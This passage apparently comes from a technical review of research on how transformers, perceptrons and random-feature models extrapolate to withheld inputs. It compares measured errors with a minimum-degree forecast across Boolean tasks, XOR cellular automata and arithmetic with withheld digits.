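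The extrapolation error arises because x₆ is frozen at +1 in training, so the network can't distinguish it from the constant 1. The target gives x₆ a weight of 0.1875 and has no constant term, but the degree rule predicts that the network will put all of this weight on the constant. The transformer and the perceptron put most of it there, and both learned the lowest-degree terms first.

A larger version had four pointer bits and 16 data bits, with windows that wrap around the end. The study reports exact figures for this version, averaged over 20 runs. The last column is for an MLP-Mixer, a network similar to a transformer but with fully connected layers instead of attention.

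| Rule applied to the window | Influence (forecast) | Transformer | Multilayer perceptron | MLP-Mixer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 2 bits | 0.0625 | 0.068 ± 0.006 | 0.062 ± 0.004 | 0.118 ± 0.016 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 0.1875 | 0.198 ± 0.015 | 0.206 ± 0.004 | 0.329 ± 0.017 |
| Majority of 3 bits | 0.0938 | 0.095 ± 0.001 | 0.099 ± 0.004 | 0.194 ± 0.022 |
| Majority of 4 bits | 0.0469 | 0.049 ± 0.002 | 0.051 ± 0.004 | 0.094 ± 0.019 |

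The transformer's errors are within 10% of the forecast in every row. This is a fairly demanding test, because the interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights would score 0.25 in each of the first three rows, regardless of the influence.

The MLP-Mixer's errors are nearly twice the forecast, although it has a weaker preference for low degree. In the 11-bit task it gave x₆ and the constant about the same weight. Some weight on x₆ is correct, but shifting weight to higher-degree terms doesn't always reduce the error. A network that splits every term evenly between a version with the frozen bit and a version without it outputs 0 on all unseen inputs. If the frozen bit has low influence, the minimum-degree interpolator is right on most of those inputs, so an output of 0 is worse. This still doesn't explain the parity row, where the MLP-Mixer's error is above 0.25.

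However, architecture alone doesn't determine how closely a network matches the influence. In other experiments with the 11-bit task, where windows wrapped around and training used a different optimizer (Adam), all three networks, including the MLP-Mixer, matched it closely.

The same study found that, even on a linear target, the degree rule can fail for a shallow model and hold for a deeper one. The target was 1 + 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4x₃ − … + 12x₁₁. If x₁₁ is frozen at +1, the training data determine only the sum of the constant and the weight on x₁₁, which is 13. The degree rule puts all 13 on the constant, which would make half the average squared error 144. Ordinary linear regression, with similar random starting values for both, splits the 13 evenly on average, and half its average squared error is about 30. In networks of several linear layers, this error moved from about 30 towards 144 as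 Abbe and colleagues added layers or made the initial weights smaller.

### A rerun in 2026

The 2026 work by Ma and colleagues is the closest to an independent replication. They built on the published code and trained transformers on the same four tasks. Their networks had 4 layers instead of 12, and they used 5 seeds. Applying the formula above to their results gives the following leakage estimates. The errors for the three pairs are averages over the withheld inputs only.

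| Target | Forecast error | Measured error | Implied leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₀x₁ | 4.0 | 1.41 ± 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Majority of three | 1.0 | 0.35 ± 0.22 | 0.41 |
| Cyclic sum | 8.0 | 4.00 ± 2.48 | 0.29 |
| Three pairs | 19.25 | 14.98 ± 0.26 | 0.12 |

As with x₀x₁, the other errors are in the predicted direction but too small. For the cyclic sum, the average error is half of what Abbe and colleagues measured, and it varied greatly between seeds. The networks got only 94% of the seen inputs right on this task, so some of the error of 4.00 comes from inputs where the degree rule predicts no error, and the leakage is somewhat higher than 0.29.

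The two studies differ in learning-rate schedule as well as depth. Ma and colleagues added a schedule to speed up training, starting the rate at 0.001 and lowering it to a tenth of that or less. Given the earlier finding about larger learning rates, the schedule is one possible cause of the leakage, but no experiment separates its effect from that of using fewer layers.

In the majority task, leakage limits how well the output's sign can be predicted. When voters 0 and 1 both vote −1, a network with leakage α outputs 2(1 − α)x₂ − 1. If voter 2 also votes −1, the sign is right for any α between 0 and 1. If voter 2 votes +1, the output is 1 − 2α, which has the wrong sign until α exceeds 1/2. Accuracy on the withheld inputs should therefore be 50% below this threshold and 100% above it. The measured accuracy was 60%, with a standard deviation of 22 points, which is almost exactly what four seeds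 at 50% and one at 100% would give. In a control run with an uninformative attention mask, accuracy was 70% ± 27, which matches three seeds at 50% and two at 100%. Typical leakage is 0.41, close to the threshold, so whether a network gets the majority right seems to depend on its random seed.

For the cyclic sum, accuracy on withheld inputs was 4%. This score must count outputs close to the exact value, so an error of several units always counts as a failure. If it counted correct signs, it would be at least 39%, because the right answer is positive on 39% of the withheld inputs and an output that is too high is still positive on those.

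### Steering the network away from the rule

Many interpolators fit the training data, so extra information about the target can favour one other than the minimum-degree interpolator. The cyclic sum doesn't change when we rotate its 15 bits, but the minimum-degree interpolator lacks this symmetry. Abbe and colleagues added a regularizer to the training loss that penalizes departures from the symmetry, and the squared error fell from 8.14 to 0.95 ± 0.13.

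In principle, the symmetry determines the output for every withheld input except one of the 4,096, the input with fifteen −1s. Any other withheld input can be rotated to put a +1 in position 0, and the training data include the rotated input. The regularizer didn't achieve this in practice. If the remaining error is all on the withheld inputs, its typical size on them is √(8 × 0.95), or about 2.8, compared with the forecast of 8.

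Ma and colleagues instead changed the architecture by adding a learnable mask to the attention scores. The mask's starting values allow attention between the bits that need to interact and suppress it elsewhere. For x₀x₁, the mask lets the first two positions attend to each other. Accuracy on the missing pattern rose from 0% to 100%, and the average squared error fell from 1.41 to 0.01. Errors on the majority and the cyclic sum were also about 0.01.

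The mask has to be surprisingly strong. At a starting strength of 5, it multiplies the unwanted attention by about 0.007 before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, yet accuracy on the missing pattern of x₀x₁ was 0%. At a strength of 10, where the factor is about 0.00005, accuracy averaged 59%, and every seed succeeded only at 20. The starting attention pattern also has to last through training. When the initial attention weights were set to produce nearly the same attention pattern without a mask, training soon changed it and accuracy on x₀x₁ remained at 0%.

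Designing these masks requires knowing in advance which bits matter, so they aren't a general method for filling gaps, but they show that the same data and loss can lead to a different interpolator. For x₀x₁, the mask also hides most of the inactive bits, and the minimum-degree bias is weaker when there are few inactive bits.

The mask worked less well on the three pairs. It reduced the error on the withheld inputs from 14.98 to 5.44, but a network that always output 0 would have done better, because the right answers there have an average square of 4.81. By the leakage formula, the mask raised α from 0.12 to 0.47, which stops the network from giving the negative of the right answer without making it give the right one.

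## Withheld patterns that transformers get right

Ordinary transformers without a mask sometimes answer correctly on withheld inputs where the degree rule predicts an error. The two clearest cases involve a logical AND and a three-bit XOR (parity written with 0s and 1s). The AND result counts against the degree rule. In the XOR experiment, the training data contain enough information to determine the missing answer, so the rule's usual prediction doesn't apply.

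### The AND of 20 bits

The AND of several bits is 1 if all of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Hattie Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer on the AND of 20 bits, with the last five bits always equal to 1. Each training input was all ones with probability 1/2, and otherwise had a single 0 placed at random among the first 15 positions. The test inputs followed the same scheme, except that the single 0 was among the last five positions. The training data contain 16 distinct inputs out of 1,048,576 possible ones, and the test adds five new inputs.

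To find the forecast, let s be the number of 0s among the first 15 bits. The AND is 1 when s = 0 and 0 when s = 1, so the function 1 − s fits every training input. If we code the bits 1 and 0 as +1 and −1, this function has degree 1 and a weight of 1/2 on each of the first 15 bits. Every other degree-1 interpolator has the same 15 weights, because changing any of these bits from 1 to 0 must lower the output by 1. The minimum-degree interpolator also gives no weight to frozen bits, so it is 1 − s.

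The minimum-degree function outputs 1 instead of 0 when the only 0 in the input is among the last five bits. It is right on the all-ones inputs, which make up half of the test set. The degree rule therefore predicts 50% test accuracy, but the transformer scored 100%.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to how attention works. One attention layer can compute the AND of all the bits by searching for a 0. At the position that produces the answer, the layer gives every 0 a much higher score than every 1. Nearly all the attention weight therefore goes to the 0s if there are any, and the layer passes on the vector for 0; otherwise it passes on the vector for 1. The search doesn't depend on position, so it finds a 0 in position 18 as easily as one in position 3. To ignore the last five bits, the network would also have to learn to distinguish positions, which wouldn't improve its fit to the training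 data. The search takes one line in RASP-L, a small programming language meant to have short programs for the tasks a transformer learns easily.

Zhou and colleagues note that the result doesn't hold for multilayer perceptrons. A likely reason is that a perceptron has separate weights for each input position, so what it learns about a 0 in one position doesn't carry over to another. Transformers can also learn to ignore positions when the data require it. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) found that transformers efficiently learn to check whether all, or any, of a selected set of bits are 1, and that some architectures still do so on longer inputs.

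The AND result is a narrower exception to the degree rule than it may seem. The function 1 minus the number of 0s among all 20 bits also fits the training data, has degree 1, and is right on all five new inputs. It is not the minimum-degree interpolator only because its squared weight at degree 1 is 20/4 = 5, while the interpolator's is 15/4 = 3.75. The transformer may therefore have learned a function of the lowest possible degree. The AND has degree 20, but it differs from this degree-1 function only on inputs with at least two 0s, which appear in neither training nor testing.

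A score of 100% doesn't show that the network gave all 20 bits equal weight either. Suppose it learned a weighted sum in which each of the last five bits has α times the weight of each of the first 15. Its output on the new inputs would be 1 − α, which is closer to 0 than to 1 for any α between 1/2 and 1.

The interpolator with the smallest sum of squared weights does better in this case. It outputs 0 on every unseen input. This makes it exactly the AND function if the answers are coded as 1 and 0, but if they are coded as +1 and −1, its output of 0 is halfway between the two. The degree rule gives the same prediction under either coding.

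### The reply, and what it leaves open

Abbe and colleagues replied in their 2024 paper that results like this seem to be "boundary cases". All 20 bits of the AND are active, so the conditions of their theorem for random-feature models don't hold.

Abbe and colleagues supported the reply with an experiment on the four-bit parity x₀x₁x₂x₃, with x₀ frozen at +1. With only these four bits as input, the transformer almost recovered the true function, so the leakage was close to 1. When they added a few inactive bits, the leakage fell rapidly and the network learned x₁x₂x₃, as minimum-degree bias predicts. The four-bit result is a clearer exception than the AND, because the network learned a degree-4 function although a degree-3 function fitted the data.

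However, transformers don't always break the degree rule when the target uses every bit. Abbe and colleagues' transformers followed it closely on the cyclic sum, which uses all 15 of its bits. The minimum-degree bias was also strong on the two-bit product with one pattern missing, even at low ambient dimensions. Abbe and colleagues suggest that the bias weakens when the ambient dimension is small compared with the degree and the size of the unseen domain. Both are large for the AND, which has degree 20 and whose training set leaves out all but 16 of the possible inputs. The cyclic sum has degree 3, and its training set leaves out an eighth of the possible inputs.

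Adding inactive bits also increases the number of distinct training inputs. With x₀ frozen, there are 8 distinct four-bit training inputs, and each extra bit doubles that number. The leakage might fall because there are more inactive bits or because the network trains on more distinct inputs. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding inactive bits while holding the number of distinct training inputs constant. The AND experiment can't, because it had no inactive bits and very few distinct inputs.

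The AND experiment also used a different transformer, with 2 layers instead of 12 and with causal attention. It was trained to predict each token in the sequence, including the input bits, rather than to minimise the squared error of one number. Causal attention alone probably doesn't explain the result. Abbe and colleagues tested it on the parity of two bits, one of them frozen, among 16 input bits. When they kept the positional embeddings, as the AND experiment did, the leakage was 0.17 for one placement of the bits and at most 0.02 for the other seven. It was 0.01 in the placement most like the AND task, with the frozen bit at the very end. Neither study isolates the effect of depth or of predicting tokens.

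The network may also get these cases right because it favours functions that it can compute without using positions. For the AND, and for four-bit parity without inactive bits, the right answer depends only on how many 0s or −1s the input contains. The minimum-degree interpolator needs positions, because it treats the frozen positions differently from the others. With inactive bits, the true function needs positions too, so it loses this advantage. The cyclic sum needs positions whether or not the network follows the degree rule. In the two-bit product without inactive bits, neither x₀x₁ nor x₀ + x₁ − 1 needs positions, so low degree can decide between the two.

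This explanation is a conjecture based on a few known results, but it could be tested by adding many inactive bits to the AND task, written with different symbols from the active bits. On Abbe and colleagues' account, the network should then start to miss 0s in the last five active positions, because the ambient dimension is large. On the alternative account, it should still answer correctly, because it can find the active bits without using positions.

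### A hidden entry in an XOR table

A one-dimensional cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A fixed table gives each cell's next value from its current value and those of its neighbours. In Rule 150, the next value is the XOR of the cell and its left and right neighbours, so the table has eight entries, one for each pattern of three bits.

In *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, Gray (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to predict how a row of 101 cells develops over four steps. To hide one of the eight patterns, Gray excluded the network's prediction for the cell's next value from the training loss wherever that pattern occurred, at any step. The network therefore received no direct feedback on that entry of the table.

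Each step is three-bit parity with one pattern withheld. For that pattern, the degree rule predicts −7 times the right answer. Predicting from similar patterns also gives the wrong answer. Changing any one bit flips the XOR, so the three patterns closest to the withheld one all have the opposite output. Gray proves that several standard methods must therefore get the withheld pattern wrong, including nearest-neighbour voting, a common form of kernel regression and random forests.

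Degree and similarity agree here for a mathematical reason. Kernel regression predicts an output from similar training examples. On bits, a common measure of similarity is rʰ, where h is the number of bits that differ and r is between 0 and 1. As Gray's proof implies, the strength with which this kernel favours a product of k out of n bits is

(1 + r)ⁿ⁻ᵏ(1 − r)ᵏ.

Each additional bit in the product multiplies this strength by (1 − r)/(1 + r), which is less than 1, so a preference for similar examples is also a preference for low degree.

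Gray counted a run as successful if it got at least 70% of the hidden outputs right. With 50 epochs (passes through the training data), 8 of 80 runs on Rule 150 succeeded, all with 010 or 101 as the hidden pattern. Gray then ran the other six patterns for 220 epochs, and 47 of the 60 runs succeeded, with the best reaching 100%. All 10 runs succeeded for four of these patterns, but only 3 did for 000 and 4 for 111.

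Accuracy on the hidden outputs averaged 10.6% across the 50-epoch runs, and most of that came from the eight successful runs. The failed runs must therefore have been wrong nearly every time, whereas guessing would have given about 50%. During training, accuracy on the hidden pattern stayed near 0% until accuracy on the supervised cells passed about 85%, and then rose sharply in the successful runs. The network seems to learn the low-degree answer first and correct it later.

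### Why later steps determine the answer

The correction is possible because the network's prediction for one step becomes its input for the next. An error on a hidden output, which the loss ignores, can therefore cause an error on a cell that the loss includes.

Suppose the hidden pattern is 010, whose correct output is 1. The table compares the true rows with the rows the network would produce if it output 0 for this pattern and the correct value for the other seven.

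| Step | True row | Row if 010 gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 0 0 1 **1** 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 **0** 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 **1** 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 **0** 0 1 0 |

After step 1 the rows differ only in the centre cell, and the loss excludes this error because the cell came from the hidden pattern. After step 2 they again differ only in the centre, but the true pattern that produced the cell is 111, which isn't hidden, so the loss includes the error.

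Once the other seven entries are known, only two tables are possible, and this example rules out the wrong one. Gray also used an equation solver to check whether the supervised cells determine the hidden outputs. They determined none of the hidden outputs with one step and all of them with two steps, where there were on average about 31 equations for 12.5 unknown cells.

XOR is then the only three-bit table that matches every supervised cell, so the degree rule has to select it, whatever its degree. Gray's successful runs therefore don't refute the rule, but they do count against the claim Gray set out to test, that transformers can only interpolate between similar examples.

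However, the argument assumes that the network applies a three-bit table to 0s and 1s. A transformer can use the whole row, and Gray fed its predicted probabilities into the next step without rounding them to 0s and 1s. So the training data may constrain the network less than the equations imply. Gray reports that for two of the eight patterns, some runs settled on a consistent alternative rule.

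By contrast, the two-bit experiment by Ma and colleagues had no later steps to supply the missing answer. When they gave their transformers learnable attention masks, initialized randomly or to all zeros, accuracy on the missing pattern stayed at 0%, so additional parameters alone were not enough.

### Results for other automata

Gray's best-known figures come partly from a different automaton, Rule D, and we shouldn't combine them with those for Rule 150. Rule D computes the next value from five cells using a mixture of XOR, AND and OR, so there are 32 patterns. Gray hid 8 of them, and all 10 runs succeeded within 50 epochs, with an average accuracy of 96.7%. When Gray rounded the predictions before feeding them back, average accuracy was 65.5% and only one run in 10 succeeded. Training on a single step gave 63.1%, about what a network would score by always giving the more common output.

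Rule D is easier than Rule 150 because it isn't a pure XOR, so similar patterns can give partly correct answers. It also has 24 visible patterns, compared with 7 for Rule 150, and Gray argues that these provide more indirect information about the hidden ones. All 10 runs still succeeded with 14 patterns hidden, but none did with 16. A single-step run on Rule 150 would test the degree rule more sharply, because the predicted accuracy on the hidden pattern is 0%.

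Gray also trained networks on Rules 30 and 106, which, like Rule 150, use three-bit patterns. In plus-or-minus-one form, the three-bit product has a weight of 1/2 in Rule 30 and −1/2 in Rule 106. With one pattern missing and only one step of data, the minimum-degree interpolator sets this weight to zero. Its forecast for the missing pattern is −3 times the right answer for six of the eight patterns and 5 times for the other two. The table splits the successful 50-epoch runs by whether the forecast has the right sign.

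| Rule | Next value | Successes, forecast sign right | Successes, forecast sign wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | left XOR centre XOR right | no such patterns | 8 of 80 |
| 30 | left XOR (centre OR right) | 17 of 20 | 24 of 60 |
| 106 | (left AND centre) XOR right | 20 of 20 | 35 of 60 |

Across Rules 30 and 106, 37 of 40 runs succeeded when the forecast had the right sign, compared with 59 of 120 when it had the wrong sign. Low degree therefore seems to affect which entries the network recovers, even when later steps provide information about all of them. This comparison can't separate degree from similarity, because a vote among the three closest patterns gives the same sign as the degree rule in all 24 cases. The hidden patterns may also differ in how strongly the later steps constrain them.

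### Withheld pairs of operators

Gray's second experiment used integers from 0 to 63 and seven operators, including XOR, AND and bit shifts. A transformer received five integers and had to identify the two operators that linked them and write out a short calculation. Gray withheld one of the 49 ordered pairs of operators at a time. The transformer's average accuracy on the withheld pair was 41.8%, compared with 4.3% for kernel regression, the best of the similarity-based methods.

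As with the automata, the training data contain indirect information about the missing cases, because each operator still appears in other pairs. For seven of the withheld pairs, Gray reports the score of a program that first learns a table for each operator from the training data and then tries every pair. The program scored at least 99.2% on all seven, while the transformer scored between 11.6% and 73.2%. The transformer did worse when it had to name the operators without writing out the intermediate results. For XOR followed by OR, for example, its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1%.

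## Multiplication and addition with withheld digit values

A bit encoded as ±1 always squares to 1, so a Fourier-Walsh expansion contains no higher powers of it. If a digit x has three or more possible values, x² cannot be reduced to a linear function of x, and training can leave out one value while still showing at least two others. This makes degree harder to define, and the forecast of extrapolation errors can depend on the definition.

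### Multiplication when one factor is always 1

Pushkin and colleagues changed the two-bit product as little as possible. Each of the fifteen inputs is −1, 0 or 1, and the target is x₁x₂. At least one of the two factors is 1 in every training example, so the training data in effect contain only multiplication by 1. They include five of the nine possible pairs of factors and omit the four made up only of −1s and 0s.

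As with bits, (x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1) = 0 on the seen inputs, so x₁ + x₂ − 1 fits the training data, and it is the only polynomial of degree 1 that does. Setting x₁ = 1 shows that the weight on x₂ must be 1, and setting x₂ = 1 shows the same for x₁. The pair (1, 1) then fixes the constant at −1.

The transformer had 12 layers and trained on 256 fresh examples at each step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ it converged, but to approximately

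(x₁ + x₂ − x₁² + x₁x₂ − x₂² + x₁²x₂²)/2,

which has degree 4 if we add up the exponents in each term. The last column of the table shows the outputs that follow from the measured weights.

| Missing pair | Right answer | Forecast | Learned formula | From measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.00 |
| (0, −1) | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1.00 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 | −1.00 |

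Pushkin and colleagues call the exact formula a hypothesis because some weights differ from ±1/2 by about 0.02. These weights belong to the terms of (1 − x₁²)(1 − x₂²), which is 1 at (0, 0) and 0 at the other eight pairs, so nearly all of the difference comes from (0, 0). At the other eight pairs, the measured weights and the formula agree to within about 0.01.

The learned formula equals min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of the two digits, on all nine pairs. This was calculated from the formula for this report, and Pushkin and colleagues do not claim it. The minimum fits the training data because no digit is larger than 1, so the smaller of 1 and t is always t. It needs degree 4 as a polynomial, but it is a short procedure: output −1 if either digit is −1, otherwise 0 if either digit is 0, and otherwise 1. The AND of several bits, which a transformer also extended to unseen inputs, is a minimum too.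 Attention might therefore use a similar search here, with −1 getting the highest score, although it would have to restrict the search to two of the 15 positions.

Leakage doesn't explain the result, because no single mixture of the forecast and the true product matches the network's outputs at all four pairs. A mixture with weight α on the true product would output −(1 − α) at (0, 0), −2(1 − α) at the two mixed pairs and −3 + 4α at (−1, −1). Matching the network requires α = 1 at (0, 0) but α = 1/2 at the other three pairs. With α = 1/2 throughout, the mixture is (x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2, which has degree 2 and fits every training example. It differs from the learned formula only at (0, 0), where it gives −1/2, so the network didn't learn even the degree-2 function closest to its outputs.

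Pushkin and colleagues suggest that nearby training examples may influence what transformers learn. Numerical closeness gives the same four answers as the minimum. The seen pair closest to (−1, 0) is (−1, 1), which is one unit away and has the answer −1, while (1, 0) is two units away. For (0, 0), both of the closest pairs have the answer 0, and for (−1, −1), both have the answer −1. In Gray's experiments on bits, similarity and low degree gave the same signs, so the results couldn't distinguish between them. Here they give different answers for (0, 0), and the network's output matches similarity.

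Using digits both below and above 1 would distinguish closeness from the minimum. If the digits run from 0 to 3, the minimum no longer fits the training data, because 1 × 2 is 2 but the minimum of 1 and 2 is 1. For the missing product 3 × 0, the closest pair in the training data is (3, 1), so closeness predicts 3. The degree rule predicts 2, and the correct answer is 0.

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the weights had not settled after 6 million steps, even though the network had trained on about 1.5 billion examples drawn from about 8 million distinct seen inputs. The weight on x₁x₂ looked likely to end up as the largest, which would rule out even a leaky version of the minimum-degree prediction. Abbe and colleagues had used the same rate on bits, where their network's output for (−1, −1) was near −3. However, they stopped training once the loss was low enough, whereas Pushkin and colleagues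 trained for longer. Pushkin and colleagues leave open the possibility that the minimum-degree bias is stronger early in training.

### A constant target and random features

In a second transformer experiment, the digits ran from −2 to 2, x₁ was always 1 in training, and the target was the constant 1. The constant 1 and the function x₁ both fit the training data. The transformer learned the constant, as the degree rule predicts. This is weak evidence for the rule, because every training answer was 1, so predicting from the closest training examples would also give 1.

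Random-feature models showed the opposite pattern. With real-valued inputs, they came close to x₁ + x₂ − 1 on the multiplication task for all four activations that Pushkin and colleagues tried, and the average weight on x₁x₂ never exceeded 0.042. But on the constant target, most of them put substantial weight on x₁. The table gives the weights on the constant and on x₁, first with input weights of the usual size and then with much smaller ones. Softplus and sigmoid are smooth activations.

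| Activation | Usual size: constant, x₁ | Small: constant, x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| (1 + z)² | 0.62, 0.37 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| ReLU | 0.56, 0.43 | 0.56, 0.43 |
| ReLU minus 1 | 0.78, 0.22 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Softplus | 0.79, 0.21 | 1.00, 0.00 |
| Sigmoid | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00, 0.00 |

The random-feature models follow the degree rule on the task where the transformer does not, but most of them depart from it on the task where the transformer follows it. They therefore do not reliably predict how transformers behave when the inputs are not bits.

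With the activation (1 + z)², each feature contains the square of every input, multiplied by a squared input weight. On bits, the squares all equal 1 and add to the constant. On other inputs they vary, so the output weights have to cancel them for the model to output a constant. This makes the penalty on the constant almost as large as the penalty on a single input. For large d, the total penalty is about d/6 times the squared weight on the constant plus d/4 times the squared weight on x₁. The two weights have to add up to 1, and the penalty is smallest at the limit mentioned earlier, (2/5)x₁ + 3/5. With the activation (1 + z)⁴, the model learned a quadratic function instead of the constant, so the learned function's degree can exceed the minimum by more than one.

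Smaller input weights restore the low-degree preference because each extra degree then increases the weight norm much more. Pushkin and colleagues prove that, as the input weights and random constants shrink towards zero, the interpolator with the smallest weight norm approaches the lowest possible degree. This holds for any real inputs if the activation is a polynomial with no zero coefficients. The theorem does not cover the rest of the degree profile. When the target was x₂² + x₂ + 1 and x₁ was always 1, the model learned a function of degree 2, the lowest possible, but the function still depended on x₁.

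ReLU gives the same weights in both columns. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that this is because ReLU is 0 at 0, and subtracting 1 from it does restore the rule. Scaling also explains the match. Halving all the input weights and random constants halves every ReLU feature. This changes only the size of the output weights, so the model learns the same function.

### Digits as points on a circle

The degree rule also holds again for random-feature models with weights of the usual size if we code the digits differently. We map digit k to e^(2πik/n), so the n digit values become the n-th roots of unity, equally spaced around the unit circle in the complex plane. For n = 2 they are +1 and −1, so bits are a special case. Pushkin and colleagues prove that, with this coding, the model again approaches the lowest possible degree as d grows if the target depends on only a few inputs and the activation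 meets some conditions.

The proof uses the symmetry of the circle. Rotating one input weight by 1/n of a full circle doesn't change how likely that weight is, but it multiplies the coefficients of terms with different powers of that input by different factors. The average product of two different terms' coefficients is therefore zero. The constant is no longer correlated with the squares, so no cancellation is needed. A term of degree k again has a squared coefficient of about 1/dᵏ.

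Circular coding also makes the product x₁x₂ represent addition modulo n, because multiplying two points on the circle adds their angles. With n = 10, for example, multiplying the codes for 7 and 5 gives the code for 2. Ordinary multiplication has no equally simple form. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) makes the same contrast for codes built from sine waves, in which adding two numbers only requires multiplying their codes component by component.

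Transformers sometimes develop circular codes during training. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) describes a network that learned multiplication and whose internal vectors for the ten digits formed a pentagonal prism, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on the other. The digit vectors of a fine-tuned network that failed at multiplication had no obvious pattern. Hwang, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Prime Fourier Embeddings*, supplied circular codes directly, with one cosine-sine pair for each of several primes. For modular arithmetic, removing a pair that mattered for the modulus lowered accuracy by 60 to 92 percentage points, while removing the others usually had no measurable effect. Circular codes can therefore be useful for arithmetic, but we can't infer from these results how a network with such codes would treat a missing digit.

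### How coding changes the forecast

A transformer learns its vector for each digit during training, so it starts with no information that 0 lies between −1 and 1. If we swapped the symbols for 0 and 1 in all the data, training would go the same way, but the number x₁ would become a quadratic function of the new labels. The target's degree as a polynomial in the integer digit values therefore can't, by itself, determine what such a network learns.

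For a prime p, multiplying the numbers 1 to p − 1 modulo p is the same operation as adding modulo p − 1, with the numbers relabelled. In *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025), a multilayer perceptron with learned vectors for its inputs does equally well on both. Without those vectors, it generalizes on addition but fails completely on multiplication.

We can avoid this dependence on labels by counting how many different digits a term involves, whatever their powers. *How to refute a random CSP* (2015) defines degree this way and shows that the degree stays the same if we replace each digit with bits that indicate its value. The next table applies three definitions of degree to the multiplication experiment.

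| Function | Powers of integers | Powers of roots of unity | Number of digits involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ − 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| min(x₁, x₂) | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The degrees in the middle column are higher because the functions still use the ordinary numbers −1, 0 and 1. If the root of unity u represents one of these numbers, the number equals (u − u²)/(i√3), which already has degree 2 in u.

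By the last definition, the function the transformer learned is no more complex than the true product. But the degree rule predicts x₁ + x₂ − 1 under all three definitions. (With roots of unity, other functions of degree 2 also fit, but their degree profiles are larger.) Switching between these codings therefore can't reconcile the rule with the transformer's outputs.

The way digits are encoded does affect the degree rule's prediction when a digit value is missing from training. Suppose x₁ is never 5 in training and the target is x₁ + x₂. If the digits are encoded as integers, any nonzero polynomial that vanishes at the other nine values of x₁ has degree at least 9. Adding such a polynomial to the target would raise its degree, so the degree rule predicts correct addition when x₁ is 5.

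If we count digits instead, every function of x₁ alone has degree at most 1, so the degree alone doesn't determine what a 5 contributes, but the degree profile does. The squared weight for x₁ is the variance of its contributions over the ten digits, which is smallest when 5 contributes the average of the other nine, 40/9 or about 4.4. The forecast for 5 + 3 is then 7.4. In general, the degree rule predicts that a missing digit k acts like (45 − k)/9, which is always closer to the middle of the range than k is. The same average applies to multiplication, where the forecast for 5 × 8 is 35.6.

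### A digit missing from one position

Testing this forecast requires withholding a digit, because a random sample of problems usually contains every digit in every position. Ma and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on a random 0.4% of all three-digit additions, and it got only 1% of the remaining sums right. Their sample of 4,000 problems is unlikely to have missed a digit, so the low accuracy reflects a shortage of data.

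Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, withheld the digit 5 from one position at a time in three-digit addition. Their model, a small transformer called NanoGPT, wrote the answer one digit at a time, either in the usual order or reversed, with the ones digit first. The table gives the accuracy on problems with a 5 in the affected position, with and without such problems in the training data.

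| Position without a 5 | Usual order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Ones | 87.5% → 76.7% | 99.9% → 66% |
| Tens | 88.7% → 78.5% | 99.95% → 94.2% |
| Hundreds | 91.8% → 83.5% | 100% → 85.5% |

Lee and colleagues didn't compute a forecast from degree. If we count digits, the missing 5 should act like 4.4, and rounding would make every one of these sums wrong, giving an accuracy of 0% rather than the measured 66% to 94%. If we use powers of integers, the rule wrongly predicts no loss for the ordinary sum. With ten roots of unity, a digit's ordinary value has degree 9, and changing what the missing 5 contributes can cancel the term of degree 9, so the rule again predicts wrong sums. The models probably got some sums right because a transformer uses the same vector for a 5 in every position, so it can apply what it learned about 5s elsewhere. The degree rule doesn't account for this because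 it treats each position as a separate input.

With reversed answers, almost all the errors fall on the unseen inputs. If both operands are random, 19% of problems have a 5 in a given position of at least one operand. When 5 is withheld from the ones position, 66% accuracy on those problems and near-perfect accuracy on the rest would give 93.5% overall, close to the measured 93.3%. The same calculation gives 98.9% for the tens and 97.2% for the hundreds, which match the measurements. With answers in the usual order, most errors fall on other problems, because the network got about 13% of all sums wrong even with no digit withheld. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the network treated the missing 5 as a 4.

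Lee and colleagues also withheld entire numbers from training, which barely affected accuracy. With up to half of the three-digit numbers missing, accuracy on those numbers stayed at 100% when answers were reversed. They compared this with low-rank matrix completion, a method for filling gaps in a table. An addition table has rank 2, meaning that every row is a combination of the same two rows, one constant and one listing the numbers in order. For numbers up to 99, NanoGPT and a rank-2 completion algorithm both began to succeed at about 1,500 examples. But the algorithm can't fill in an empty row, because no entry shows how much to add.

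Here the degree rule does better than matrix completion if its inputs are digits. The true sum is a weighted sum of the operands' digits, so it has degree 1. The remaining numbers still include every digit in every position, which is enough to determine what each digit contributes. The rule therefore predicts correct sums for the missing numbers. If each whole number were a single symbol, the rule would treat a missing 800 as 499, the average of the other numbers.

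An older experiment with image-classification networks also shows the difference between missing numbers and missing digits. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Arithmetic addition of two integers by deep image classification networks*, trained networks on pictures of sums such as 66 + 65. Leaving out any one number caused no errors. Leaving out 33 to 37 and 62 to 68 caused a few errors, mostly when both operands were among the missing numbers, and most of the wrong answers were too small by 10. For 66 + 65, the network assigned a probability of 0.55 to 121 and 0.44 to the correct answer, 131. When all the numbers from 60 to 69 were missing, so that a 6 never appeared in the tens place, performance collapsed.

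### A digit missing from every operand

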